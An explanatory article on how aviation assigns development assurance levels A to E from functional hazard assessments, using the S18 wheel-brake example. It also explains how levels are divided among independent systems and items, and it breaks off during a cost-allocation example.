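# How aviation assigns development assurance levels from aircraft hazards, and what this means for assessing general-purpose AI models

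## What is a development assurance level?

A development assurance level (DAL) is a grade from A to E for how rigorously engineers must develop a function of a civil aircraft, or the software and electronics that perform it. The grade depends on the harm that could result if the function went wrong. Level A applies when the aircraft and the people in it could be lost. Level E applies when safety would not be affected, and it imposes no obligations. The levels grade the development work, meaning how carefully engineers write down what a system must do, how they check the design against those requirements, who does the checking and what records they keep.

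Manufacturers encounter these levels when they apply for a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's approval of a new aircraft design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the European Union.

### Aircraft, systems and items

Engineers describe an airplane in three layers. The top layer is the whole aircraft and its functions. A function is something the airplane must do, such as slow down on the ground, regardless of how it does it. The middle layer is the systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to satisfy the main safety rule for airplane systems, defines a system as a combination of parts that performs one or more functions. Wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings after touchdown)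 are different systems that slow an airplane on the ground. The bottom layer is the items, which are single pieces of software or electronic hardware, such as the program inside the computer that controls the brakes.

Harm occurs only at the top of this breakdown, at the level of the whole airplane. A wrong number in a brake computer's memory injures nobody by itself, but it could make the airplane run off the end of a runway, which may injure many people. To judge how much the wrong number matters, an engineer has to know which system the computer belongs to, what the airplane relies on that system for, and what else could stop the airplane if the brakes failed.

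### Failures, development errors and failure conditions

Things can go wrong in an airplane because of a failure or a development error. A failure occurs when a component stops working as intended, for example because a valve has worn out or a solder joint has cracked. A development error is a mistake that people made in the requirements, design or implementation. Under the FAA circular, errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

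Suppose engineers write a requirement that a brake computer treat the airplane as stopped whenever the wheel-speed sensor reads zero. They have forgotten that the sensor also reads zero when a locked wheel skids over ice. The programmers implement the requirement faithfully. Even if no part ever fails, the computer will give the wrong output when a wheel locks on an icy runway, in every airplane that carries it.

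Aviation assesses harm in terms of failure conditions. A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people. Its description includes the phase of flight, any adverse weather or operating conditions, and outside events. Loss of braking at the gate and loss of braking just after touchdown on a short, wet runway are therefore separate failure conditions, even if the same valve causes both.

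### Five severity classes and their probability targets

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five severity classes and sets a limit on how often conditions in each class may occur. Engineers decide which class a condition belongs to in the functional hazard assessment, a study they begin early in the design. The table summarizes the classes and limits in the FAA circular. The letters in its last column are the levels that the industry standards pair with each class.

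| Severity class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on people | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Normally lost | Two or more deaths; pilots dead or incapacitated | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots; pilots too burdened to be relied on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
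| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the pilots | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Discomfort; slightly more work for the pilots | Probable | About 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D |
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

The numbers are averages. An analyst predicts how many times the condition will occur over the working lives of all airplanes of the type, then divides by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flies 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. At 10⁻³ per hour, a given minor condition would occur about 60 times in the life of each airplane. A major one at 10⁻⁵ would occur about 600 times across the fleet, so it would never occur on many of the airplanes. A hazardous one at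 10⁻⁷ would occur about six times across the fleet, and a catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹ would most likely never occur (the expected number is 0.06). The circular describes these last two limits in similar terms. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the total life of all airplanes of a type, and the FAA does not anticipate that an extremely improbable one will occur at all.

The figure of one in a billion has a rather homely origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was drawing up standards for the supersonic Concorde, it took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that the design of systems accounted for a tenth of these, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard on an airplane to check that total proved impractical.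 So the authority assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Two of the three inputs were rough guesses. The FAA has kept the values because it considers airplanes designed this way to have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the values as goals for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the analyst believes that failure to be. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

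### Why probability targets do not cover mistakes

The arithmetic works well for parts that break. For example, a catastrophe might require two failures together, one of them latent, meaning that nobody notices it when it happens. If the latent failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being present, and the other failure occurs once in a million hours, the combination occurs at 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. The analyst can get the rates from tests and service records. The multiplication is valid as long as the two failures are independent.

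A development error undermines both steps. In the brake computer example, the designers might install a second computer as a backup. If the software in both is written to the same faulty requirement, both will give the wrong output on the same icy runway at the same moment. The backup protects against a cracked solder joint in the first computer, but not against the error in the requirement.

The other problem is that nobody has a rate to put into the calculation. Software with a mistake in it will misbehave as often as the conditions that trigger the mistake occur, such as icy runways and locked wheels. But engineers can't work out that frequency until they know what the mistake is, and once they know, they will correct it. The mistakes that matter are the ones that remain in the airplane because no one has found them. The FAA therefore applies its probability numbers only to what it calls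 "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

Testing offers a way round this for simple systems. The FAA still accepts exhaustive tests and direct inspection for systems that perform few functions and interact little with the rest of the airplane, because such checks can characterize their behavior completely. For complex or closely integrated systems, the agency says exhaustive testing may not be feasible, either because engineers cannot determine all the states that the system and its neighboring systems can be in, or because there are too many tests to run. A device with only a hundred on-off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, trying each of them once would take about 40 trillion years, and that ignores the order in which the inputs arrive, which often affects how software behaves.

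Testing a sample instead would take too long. By a standard statistical rule, an engineer who wants to be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about three billion hours of realistic operation without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one airplane, or 340 years for a thousand airplanes. Any change to the software would also cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count.

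Because nobody can count the mistakes left in a complex system, aviation authorities regulate the development effort. They ask for development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic actions that give an adequate level of confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Under the FAA's circular, the rigor of development assurance should depend on how severely the airplane could be affected if the system malfunctions or loses its functions. The program's complexity, size and price do not affect the required rigor, and neither does the developer's opinion of how likely it is to fail.

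A function whose misbehavior could be catastrophic starts at development assurance level A, a hazardous one at B, a major one at C, a minor one at D, and one with no safety effect at E. Each higher level requires more work and more evidence from developers. The level governs the search for mistakes, while the probability limit applies to parts that break, and a system with a catastrophic failure condition has to satisfy both. Level A therefore doesn't mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, though people easily read it that way because A and 10⁻⁹ are in the same row of the table.

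### How the documents fit together

The legal basis for the procedure is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which applies to transport category airplanes, broadly the airliners and larger business jets. It requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure, that hazardous ones be extremely remote, and that major ones be remote. It does not prescribe a method for meeting these requirements, and it does not mention levels A to E. EASA has a matching provision in CS-25, its certification specifications for large airplanes.

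Four industry documents describe the method. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes two of them as Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs), and RTCA, a standards organization in Washington, publishes the other two. For the brake computer, engineers first use the safety assessment techniques in ARP4761 to identify what could go wrong with slowing down on the ground and how bad it would be. They then use that result and ARP4754, which covers the development of aircraft and systems, to give the function its level and pass levels down to the parts that perform it. The computer's program gets its own level, which the programmers look up in DO-178C to see what work they must do. The engineers who design the computer's custom electronics do the same with DO-254. ARP4754 calls the level of a function a functional development assurance level (FDAL) and the level of an item, such as the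 program or the electronics, an item development assurance level (IDAL).

None of these four documents is law, and neither are the FAA circulars that recognize them. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), also called AC 20-174, recognizes ARP4754 as an acceptable method, but not the only one. But an applicant who uses ARP4754 must propose the FDALs and IDALs in a certification plan and justify each one, and the FAA must agree to the plan. The FAA can also ask for more evidence or a different design if following the method would not make an airplane comply with the regulation. A separate circular takes precedence for small airplanes, and its levels may differ from those for airliners.

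### From three categories to five levels

The safety criteria in section 25.1309 date from 1970. The FAA's first circular on them, issued in September 1982, sorted functions into critical, essential and non-essential. The FAA now explains that critical meant the same as catastrophic, non-essential was in practice the same as minor, and essential covered everything now classed as hazardous or major. The essential group therefore included both functions whose failure might kill a few passengers and functions whose failure would make the crew's work harder.

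DO-178B, the predecessor of the current software standard, introduced the five letters in December 1992. It put hazardous conditions at level B and major ones at level C. The FAA's 1988 circular had only implied a class between major and catastrophic, which the FAA called "severe major", while the European authorities kept the word "hazardous". The FAA did not adopt "hazardous" in its regulation until August 2024, through the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule brought the American text closer to the European one, chiefly so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two sets of requirements for the same design. It also tightened the treatment of latent failures, after such failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

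DO-178B covered only software, and a software team cannot judge for itself how much an airplane depends on its program. The documents for the layers above software followed in 1996, with ARP4754 published in November, according to Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, and ARP4761 in December. DO-254 extended the approach to electronic hardware in April 2000. Concern about the layers above the single item kept growing, and in 1998 a working group that advised the FAA warned that techniques suited to conventional, simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones, especially those that relied on electronics and software. The first revision of the system-level document, SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), introduced the terms FDAL and IDAL. DO-178C replaced DO-178B a year later.

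SAE International published the current revisions in December 2023, releasing *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) together with ARP4761A, the first revision of the safety assessment document in 27 years. SAE wrote both jointly with EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation, which publishes the same texts as ED-79B and ED-135. In EUROCAE's announcement (2023), one of the leaders of the European group described the work as a decade-long effort. The new text evidently left some questions open, since the two bodies issued a joint clarification in June 2026. SAE published it as *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), and EUROCAE published its own version, which *New Publication* (2026) describes as help with passages that readers might misinterpret.

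Official recognition has lagged behind the revised documents. AC 20-174, which the FAA lists as active, names revision A and its date. No replacement seemed close in late November 2026, when the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed three drafts, all on other subjects. Yet in its 2024 circular on section 25.1309, the FAA cites ARP4754 and ARP4761 without revision letters and asks applicants to use the latest version. A manufacturer in the United States therefore has specific recognition for revision A but a general instruction that leads to revision B, and has to settle with the FAA in its certification plan which one to use. In Europe, EUROCAE treats ED-79B as superseding the earlier edition, but it is unclear whether EASA has updated its formal guidance to match. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), a proposal for amending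 the large-airplane specifications, includes "Safety assessment standards" among its twenty items.

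## How does the hazard assessment set the level of a function?

Engineers set the level of a function by working out the worst that could happen if it went wrong. They do this in the functional hazard assessment (FHA), first for the whole aircraft and then for each of its systems. The FHA comes before any detailed safety analysis, and the FAA expects manufacturers to update it as the design develops. Assessors only need to know what the airplane must do and how people will fly it, so they can start before anyone has designed components such as a brake computer.

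ARP4761 illustrates the method with the wheel brakes of an airliner. A companion document, SAE's *AIR6110*, works through the brakes of an imaginary airplane, the S18, in more detail. The S18 has two engines, room for 300 to 350 passengers and eight braked wheels, four on each main landing gear.

### Listing the functions

The assessors begin by listing everything the aircraft must do. The S18 has nine basic functions, according to *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), a study by an Italian research institute and Boeing. They include keeping the structure intact, generating power, controlling the aircraft in the air and controlling it on the ground. Ground control includes controlling the aircraft's speed, which includes slowing it down.

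At this level the assessors ignore how the aircraft will slow down, so the failure conditions they find will still hold if the designers later replace hydraulic brakes with electric ones. The drawback is that if the assessors leave a function off the list, they will find none of its failure conditions, and nobody will give it a level. The FAA relies on experienced engineers, and on early talks between the manufacturer and the authority, to catch such gaps.

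### Finding the ways each function can fail

For each function, the assessors consider four kinds of misbehavior. For slowing down on the ground, they are:

- **Total loss:** the pilots try to slow the airplane and nothing happens.
- **Partial loss:** the airplane slows less than it should, or only the wheels on one side brake.
- **Erroneous operation:** the airplane slows by the wrong amount, for instance because the anti-skid system releases wheels that are not skidding.
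- **Unintended operation:** the brakes come on when nobody has asked for them.

The assessors consider each kind of failure with and without a warning to the crew, and in every phase of flight where it could matter. With four phases (taxi, takeoff roll, rejected takeoff and landing), that makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations for a single function. Many will have the same effects, but the assessors have to consider them before merging them. They also look at functions together, because losing two at once may be worse than losing either alone.

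### Judging the effects

Next, the assessors write down what each failure condition would do to the airplane, the pilots, the other people on board and anyone nearby, such as ground crew. They give each effect one of the five severity classes, and the condition takes the class of its most severe effect.

An airplane that cannot slow down will often run off the runway, and the harm depends largely on its speed when it does. The American, European, Brazilian and Canadian authorities, which coordinate their rules for large airplanes through a group called CATA, have agreed on minimum hazard classes for such events. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024) classifies a failure as catastrophic if it makes the airplane leave the runway at more than 60 knots, at least hazardous between 30 and 60 knots, and at least major at 30 knots or less.

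A rough calculation illustrates why a warning matters. Suppose an airplane touches down at 140 knots (72 m/s) and its brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers all fail. Air drag and rolling resistance alone slow it by, say, 0.7 m/s². After a distance *d* in meters, its speed *v* is given by

v² = 72² − 2 × 0.7 × d.

If the crew has no warning and 1,800 meters of runway ahead, the airplane will reach the end at about 52 m/s (100 knots), which is classified as catastrophic. If a warning comes on during cruise, the crew can divert to an airport where they will have 3,300 meters ahead of them after touchdown. The airplane will then reach the end at about 24 m/s (46 knots), which is classified as hazardous based on speed, and fire trucks will be waiting and the passengers braced.

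The severity also depends on the phase of flight and whether the pilots know about the failure. If the airplane lost the same function while taxiing at 20 knots and ran off the taxiway, the condition would be at least major. Pilots who knew about the problem might let the airplane roll to a stop on an open stretch and call for a tug, which would hardly affect safety.

### Setting the level from the worst case

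A function's worst failure condition sets its development assurance level (FDAL). Slowing the aircraft on the ground has at least one catastrophic failure condition, so its FDAL is A, even though milder versions of the failure exist.

The level also does not depend on whether regulations require the equipment. The FAA notes that some required systems, such as transponders, may have only minor failure conditions, while automatic flight systems, which it does not require, may have catastrophic ones.

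### Passing requirements down to the systems

Several systems help an airplane slow down, so engineers have to decide what each one must contribute. They do this in the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, where they work out which combinations of failures in the proposed systems would produce each failure condition of the aircraft. They then turn the results into requirements. The brake team, for example, might receive a level for its function, a limit on how often all wheel braking may fail, and a requirement that the brakes not depend on the same hydraulic line as the spoilers.

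Each system team then does its own FHA, asking the same questions about a narrower function. SAE gives five safety requirements for the S18's wheel brakes, which Bozzano and colleagues reproduce. Each requirement limits how often a failure condition may occur. The classes in the table follow from those limits, but the reasons are inferred from how an airplane would behave. V1 is the highest speed during the takeoff roll at which the crew can still decide to stop within the runway available.

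| Failure condition | Phase | Class | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking, with or without warning | Landing or rejected takeoff | Hazardous | The airplane may overrun, but reversers and spoilers still slow it |
| Loss of braking on one side, together with loss of the rudder or nose-wheel steering | Landing or rejected takeoff | Hazardous | The airplane pulls to one side and the pilots have few ways to correct it |
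| Unintended braking that locks all wheels | Takeoff roll before V1 | Hazardous | Tires may burst and steering suffers, but there is room to stop |
| Unintended braking of all wheels | Takeoff roll after V1 | Catastrophic | There is too little runway to stop, and the brakes keep the airplane from reaching flying speed |
| Undetected, unintended braking of one wheel, without locking it | Takeoff | Catastrophic | The brake overheats, and the crew retract it into the wheel bay, where it could start a fire |

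The severity rating for unintended braking of all the wheels rises from hazardous to catastrophic when the airplane passes V1, the takeoff decision speed. A single dragging wheel is rated more severe than eight locked ones, presumably because the crew would immediately feel eight locked wheels and stop, but would take off without noticing one that was dragging.

The table also shows that wheel braking is a level A function because the brakes might come on by themselves. Losing all wheel braking is classified as hazardous, which on its own would lead to level B. A team that considered only the brakes failing to stop the aircraft would have chosen too low a level.

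After its FHA, the team examines its proposed design in a preliminary system safety assessment. The first S18 design had one brake computer and one hydraulic circuit, with a reserve of stored pressure. The assessment led the team to also require at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure and a two-channel computer with several modes of braking.

In the revised design, the computer normally controls each of the eight wheels separately through a "green" circuit. If the green pressure fails or the computer is no longer valid, a valve switches to a "blue" circuit, in which the pedals mechanically brake the wheels in pairs. If the blue pump also fails, the stored pressure takes over. Such redundancy can justify lower levels for some parts, but the function stays at level A.

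The S18 designs are a published teaching example that engineers had checked by hand. Bozzano and colleagues rebuilt the successive designs as formal models, which software can check far more thoroughly than people can check a drawing, and found that a flaw affected more of the designs than SAE had reported.

### Sending findings back up

A system team may discover a problem that affects the hazard assessment of the whole aircraft. Suppose the brake team classed the loss of wheel braking as hazardous because it expected the spoilers and reversers to keep working. It then finds that a leak in one hydraulic line would disable both the brakes and the spoilers, a case the FAA also mentions. The brake team cannot classify this combined failure alone, since it does not control the other systems. It must report the problem to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft, who may reconsider the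 class or require separate hydraulic lines. The FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major by themselves may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

When the design is final, the engineers go back up through the same layers. They check each finished system against its requirements in a system safety assessment, then consider all the systems together in an aircraft safety assessment.

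The links between the layers can break. The authorities in CATA noticed that manufacturers were failing to record some operating requirements, such as the runway width the airplane needs, as requirements on the whole aircraft. When they later modified the airplane, the manufacturers did not reconsider these requirements.

ARP4761A strengthened this part of the procedure but kept the basic logic of the FHA. The 1996 edition, ARP4761, went from the hazard assessments to the preliminary assessment of each system, without a preliminary assessment of the whole aircraft. ARP4754A introduced that step in 2010, and ARP4761A added detailed methods for it and for the final aircraft safety assessment. It also added an analysis of cascading effects, which traces how a failure in one system spreads to others. The detailed rules for assigning levels moved from ARP4754 to ARP4761A.

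### Where judgment enters

The procedure is orderly, but people still have to judge how bad each failure would be, and much of that judgment concerns the pilots. The FAA describes the classification of failure conditions as "necessarily qualitative".

In the diversion example, the failure was less severe because the crew reacted well to a warning. To count on such a reaction, a manufacturer has to verify that the warning will come on and that the pilots will recognize it and have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the pilots respond correctly. The analyst could therefore treat a response as always correct even if real crews would get it wrong one time in twenty. Assumptions about how pilots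 would respond were central to the 737 MAX accidents.

The agency does require some safeguards against optimistic assessments. Manufacturers must consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. They must also treat the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, classified as major unless they can demonstrate otherwise.

Pilots may have little time and only faint clues to recognize a failure. In a landing described in Airbus Safety First, the manufacturer's safety magazine, the automatic brakes engaged normally after touchdown at a ground speed of 142 knots, but then the crew felt the deceleration drop. One pilot saw that the light confirming deceleration had gone out and announced that the automatic braking was lost. The other applied full manual braking, but they felt no improvement and turned to the procedure for loss of braking. At 142 knots, each second of hesitation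 uses 73 meters of runway.

CATA notes that some airplanes inhibit certain alerts at certain speeds during takeoff to keep the pilots' workload down. The same failure may then trigger a warning at one speed but not at another, and the assessors have to consider both cases.

In complicated cases, engineers may need to confirm the crew's response with simulator, ground or flight tests. The FAA asks the manufacturer to document whether it based each class on analysis or on such tests. Tests can correct a bad guess about how hard a task is. They are weaker evidence of how crews respond to a surprise, since pilots who expect a failure may react faster than pilots on an ordinary flight.

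Experts can also disagree about the harm itself. Before the four authorities agreed on their speed limits, FAA policy classed an uncontrolled runway excursion as catastrophic at about 30 knots or more and hazardous below that, unless the manufacturer could justify another class. EASA used a scale of speeds. Manufacturers considered the stricter approach excessive because system failures had caused few excursions. The authorities took up the question in December 2017 and closed it in November 2024, according to CATA. A failure that sends an airplane off the runway at 45 knots would have pointed to level A under the old FAA policy but could point to level B under the agreed minimum.

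The agreed limits depend on assumptions about the runway and the weather. Analysts assume a crosswind of at least 10 knots and an airport at 5,000 feet. They may ignore buildings and vehicles near the runway because they assume the airport meets international standards. They also assume a dry runway as the baseline, and CATA has not yet settled when and how they should allow for wet or contaminated runways.

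This last gap seems to matter. In 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on 11 runway overruns. In 10 of them, braking friction was substantially lower than the FAA's value for a wet runway. In nine, the most likely explanation was moderate to heavy rain and the deeper water it left. These figures don't measure how often brakes fail, but they suggest that a failure which looks survivable on a dry runway could be much worse in heavy rain.

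The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from the rule on failure conditions in section 25.1309(b), and so from the usual analysis, because another rule already prevents them from more than doubling the distance the airplane needs to stop under braking. The agency considers this limit safe enough. It adds that these failures could happen in such varied circumstances that no structured analysis could determine how often they would occur or what would result. CATA still expects manufacturers to consider the risk of running off the runway at the level of the whole aircraft.

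### What the assessment leaves out

The hazard assessment must account for events outside the airplane, such as gusts, ice, lightning and bird strikes. But the FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from its definition of external events. Security has its own standards, including DO-326 on the security process, DO-356 on methods and DO-355 on keeping aircraft secure in service.

This division limits what a buyer or a regulator can infer from a level. Unintended braking after V1 is catastrophic whether a programming mistake or an intruder causes it. However, the usual argument for redundancy, that two independent channels are very unlikely to fail in the same hour, assumes that nobody is trying to make them fail. An attacker might corrupt both channels and wait for the worst moment, so Level A does not imply that a system can resist an attack.

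Critics argue that the procedure also misses some accidental hazards, especially those in which every part works as designed. One alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts study how pilots, software and machinery control one another and ask when each command would be unsafe. A 2014 MIT report applied STPA to the wheel-brake example in ARP4761. As quoted in the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, the report concluded that STPA found hazards the ARP4761 process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

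In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) agreed that safety engineers need better methods than the traditional ones, but was wary of generalizing from one reworked example. His caution seems right, because ARP4761 uses the example to teach a method, and a team assessing a real brake system would probably look further. Still, assessors who ask only how a function can fail could overlook the kind of hazards that the MIT report lists as missing.

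Language models may help people think of more possibilities. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses them to propose scenarios based on past incident reports. These scenarios cover hazards in daily operations rather than those in the FHA, and human analysts classify their severity.

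## How is a function's level divided among the systems and items that perform it?

The hazard assessment assigns a level to each function, but programmers and electronics engineers need levels for the items they build. Giving every item the level of the function it serves would be simplest, but it would be expensive, and manufacturers would get no credit for designing an airplane in which one mistake cannot cause an accident by itself. For example, slowing the aircraft on the ground is a level A function, so all the software and electronics in the wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers would have to be level A.

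Under ARP4754, engineers can give some systems and items a lower level if several of them would have to go wrong together to cause the hazard. The current rules date from the 2010 revision. Beland (2008), a Boeing engineer, presented a draft of them at an FAA conference for the SAE and EUROCAE committees. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, the presentation, explained that engineers had not always based levels on a rigorous safety analysis and had often wrongly linked them to probabilities.

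### Finding what has to go wrong together

Engineers start by identifying which functions or items would have to misbehave for a given failure condition to occur. A functional failure set is a group of functions or items whose joint misbehavior is enough to cause that condition. Under Beland's definition, a set can have a single member or span different systems, and the misbehavior can come from a random failure or a development error.

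Engineers can find functional failure sets by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure condition at the top and branches down to its causes. Causes meet at an AND gate if all of them must occur, and at an OR gate if any one is enough. Engineers follow the gates down to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of causes that produce the failure condition but would not do so if any one cause were absent. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, treat functional failure sets as equivalent to minimal cut sets. This lets them assign levels with software that already finds cut sets for other purposes.

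A small example in Sorokos (2017), *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels*, has four items, which could be two sensors, a processor and a display. The system fails if the display fails, if the processor fails, or if both of the sensors that feed the processor fail. It therefore has three functional failure sets:

- {display}
- {processor}
- {sensor 1, sensor 2}

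Suppose the failure would be hazardous, which corresponds to level B. The display and the processor must both be level B, because an error in either one is enough. If the sensors are independent, one can be level B and the other level D, or both can be level C. (One of the allocations that Sorokos lists puts the processor at level C. This appears to be a slip, since the processor can cause the failure alone.)

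Analysts also multiply the probabilities of the part failures in a cut set to estimate how likely they are to happen together. Analysts cannot do this for development errors, so engineers choose from a short list of permitted combinations of levels.

### The permitted combinations

If a set has only one member, that member takes the full level of the failure condition. In a larger set, every member takes the full level unless the members are independent. If they are independent, engineers can either give one member the full level or give two members one level lower. In either case, the remaining members may be up to two levels below the full level.

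These lower levels have a further limit. Engineers must consider the worst effect an error in each member could have on its own, across all the failure conditions that member contributes to. Except for the members that carry the full level or one level lower, each member's level must be at least as high as that effect would require. The table gives the combinations in Beland's draft.

| Failure condition | One member, or members not independent | Independent: one at the full level | Independent: two at one level lower |
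|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, others at least C | B and B, others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | B, others at least D | C and C, others at least D |
| Major | C | C, others according to their own effects | D and D, others according to their own effects |
| Minor | D | D, others according to their own effects | All according to their own effects |
| No safety effect | E | E | E |

Sorokos and colleagues turn the published 2010 rules into arithmetic by setting A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1 and E = 0. If the failure condition has level *k*, the members of each set must satisfy one of these conditions:

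- one member has at least *k*, and every other member has at least *k* − 2; or
- two members have at least *k* − 1, and every other member has at least *k* − 2.

For a catastrophic condition, *k* is 4, so the members can be at levels 4 and 2 (A and C in the table) or at 3, 3 and 2 (B, B and C). For a hazardous condition, *k* and each member's level are one lower.

For a major condition, *k* is 2, so the formula permits 2 and 0 (C and E), or 1, 1 and 0 (D, D and E). The table sets no minimum for the additional members of a major set, but E is the lowest level, so the table and the formula agree. For a minor condition, *k* is 1, so *k* − 2 is −1, which Sorokos treats as E. Two independent members can both be at E, so engineers may need no development assurance for two items whose joint errors would have only a minor effect.

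The formula's agreement with the table depends on the analyst including every failure condition. Suppose a program contributes to one major condition together with a second program, and can cause another major condition alone. An analyst who applied the formula only to the joint condition might put the program at level E. The table requires level C, because the program can cause the other condition by itself. The formula also gives level C once the analyst includes that condition, whose set contains only this program.

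Engineers can also easily misuse the formula by applying it twice. An engineer could replace a level A function with two level B functions, then treat each of those as a new starting point and replace it with two at level C. The level A function would then depend on four level C developments. Beland jokingly called this "DALgebra". His draft forbids it by requiring engineers to stay in the same row of the table, however many times they break a function down. For a catastrophic condition, every breakdown must still contain at least one member at level A or two at level B.

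Beland's draft has further provisions for particular cases:

- **A single level A member:** This is acceptable, but the authority may ask the manufacturer for more proof that its development work was rigorous enough.
- **Members that are not equally available:** The higher level should generally go to the member that is available more of the time. Otherwise the airplane might often have to rely on the less rigorously developed one.
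- **Simple parts:** Engineers can treat relays, valves and simple logic devices as equivalent to level A if they have validated the requirements and fully tested or analyzed the parts.
- **Protection against outside events:** For a system that guards against something like windshear or fire, the level can depend partly on how probable the event is. This does not apply to operations that the crew plan, such as automatic landings.

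### What counts as independent

Two members can share an error because their engineers worked from the same requirements or used the same design. Engineers therefore consider independence of requirements and independence of design separately.

Members have functional independence if they perform different functions under different requirements. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an airplane, but by different means, so a mistake in the requirements for anti-skid braking should not affect the reversers. It also guards against two teams misreading the same requirement in the same way.

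Members have item independence, which the draft called design independence, if their designs differ. This guards against errors in software, electronic hardware, the programming language and design tools. Two brake computers with different programs but the same requirements may have item independence, but they lack functional independence, as in the icy-runway example.

The level of a function (its FDAL) can only be lower if there is functional independence, and the level of an item (its IDAL) can only be lower if there is item independence. For a catastrophic condition with two members, the possibilities are:

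| Functional independence | Item independence | Levels of the functions | Levels of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A and A | A and A |
| No | Yes | A and A | A and C, or B and B |
| Yes | No | A and C, or B and B | A for the items they have in common |
| Yes | Yes | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B |

Beland warned about a problem with the last row. Suppose the brakes have a level A function and a level C program, while the reversers have a level C function and a level A program. The functions satisfy the rules, and so do the programs. But a mistake in the brake program could combine with a mistake in the reversers' requirements, and engineers would have looked for both mistakes with only level C rigor. Engineers have to check such combinations and raise a level where necessary.

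Some other kinds of separation do not affect the levels because they do not make two designs less likely to contain the same mistake. For example, manufacturers may run two cables along different sides of the airplane so that one fire cannot destroy both, or have one engineer test what another has written.

Manufacturers must substantiate any independence they claim. In practice, they examine pairs of components for what they have in common. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, describe a program that automates the start of this work. It lists every pair of component failures that occur in the same minimal cut set for the most severe failure conditions, then ranks each pair by the size of the smallest set in which it occurs. If that set has only two members, a shared cause would produce the failure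 condition by itself, so designers must address it. If the set has three members, the method only suggests mitigation, and if it has four or more, the method treats a shared cause as not immediately dangerous. Lanzani and colleagues note that the industry does not assign probabilities to shared causes because it has no practical way of finding them.

### Why integration keeps the full level

When engineers divide a level A function between two level B members, Beland's draft still requires level A for the work of integrating them. For a hazardous condition, it requires level B for that work.

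An error made during integration can defeat both members at once. Suppose two teams each develop a braking channel correctly, and a third team specifies when the airplane should switch from one to the other. If that specification is wrong, the airplane might switch to a channel that has no hydraulic pressure, even though neither channel contains a mistake. The engineers responsible for the whole system also claim that the members are independent. If they overlook something that both members use, the members' lower levels are not justified.

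A manufacturer that builds two level B items to perform a level A function saves work on the items, but it still has to define the function, allocate the requirements and check the combined system at level A.

### Choosing the cheapest allocation

Several allocations can satisfy the rules, and manufacturers will usually want the cheapest. Finding it is harder when an item appears in several functional failure sets, because the level chosen for one set affects what the other sets need.

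Sorokos and colleagues illustrate this with four members and four sets. Each set belongs to a different level A function:

- {1}
- {1, 2}
- {2, 3}
- {2, 3, 4}

They assume that developing a member costs 50 at level A, 40 at B, 20 at C, 5 at D and nothing at E. These figures are invented, but they reflect the greater work that higher levels require.

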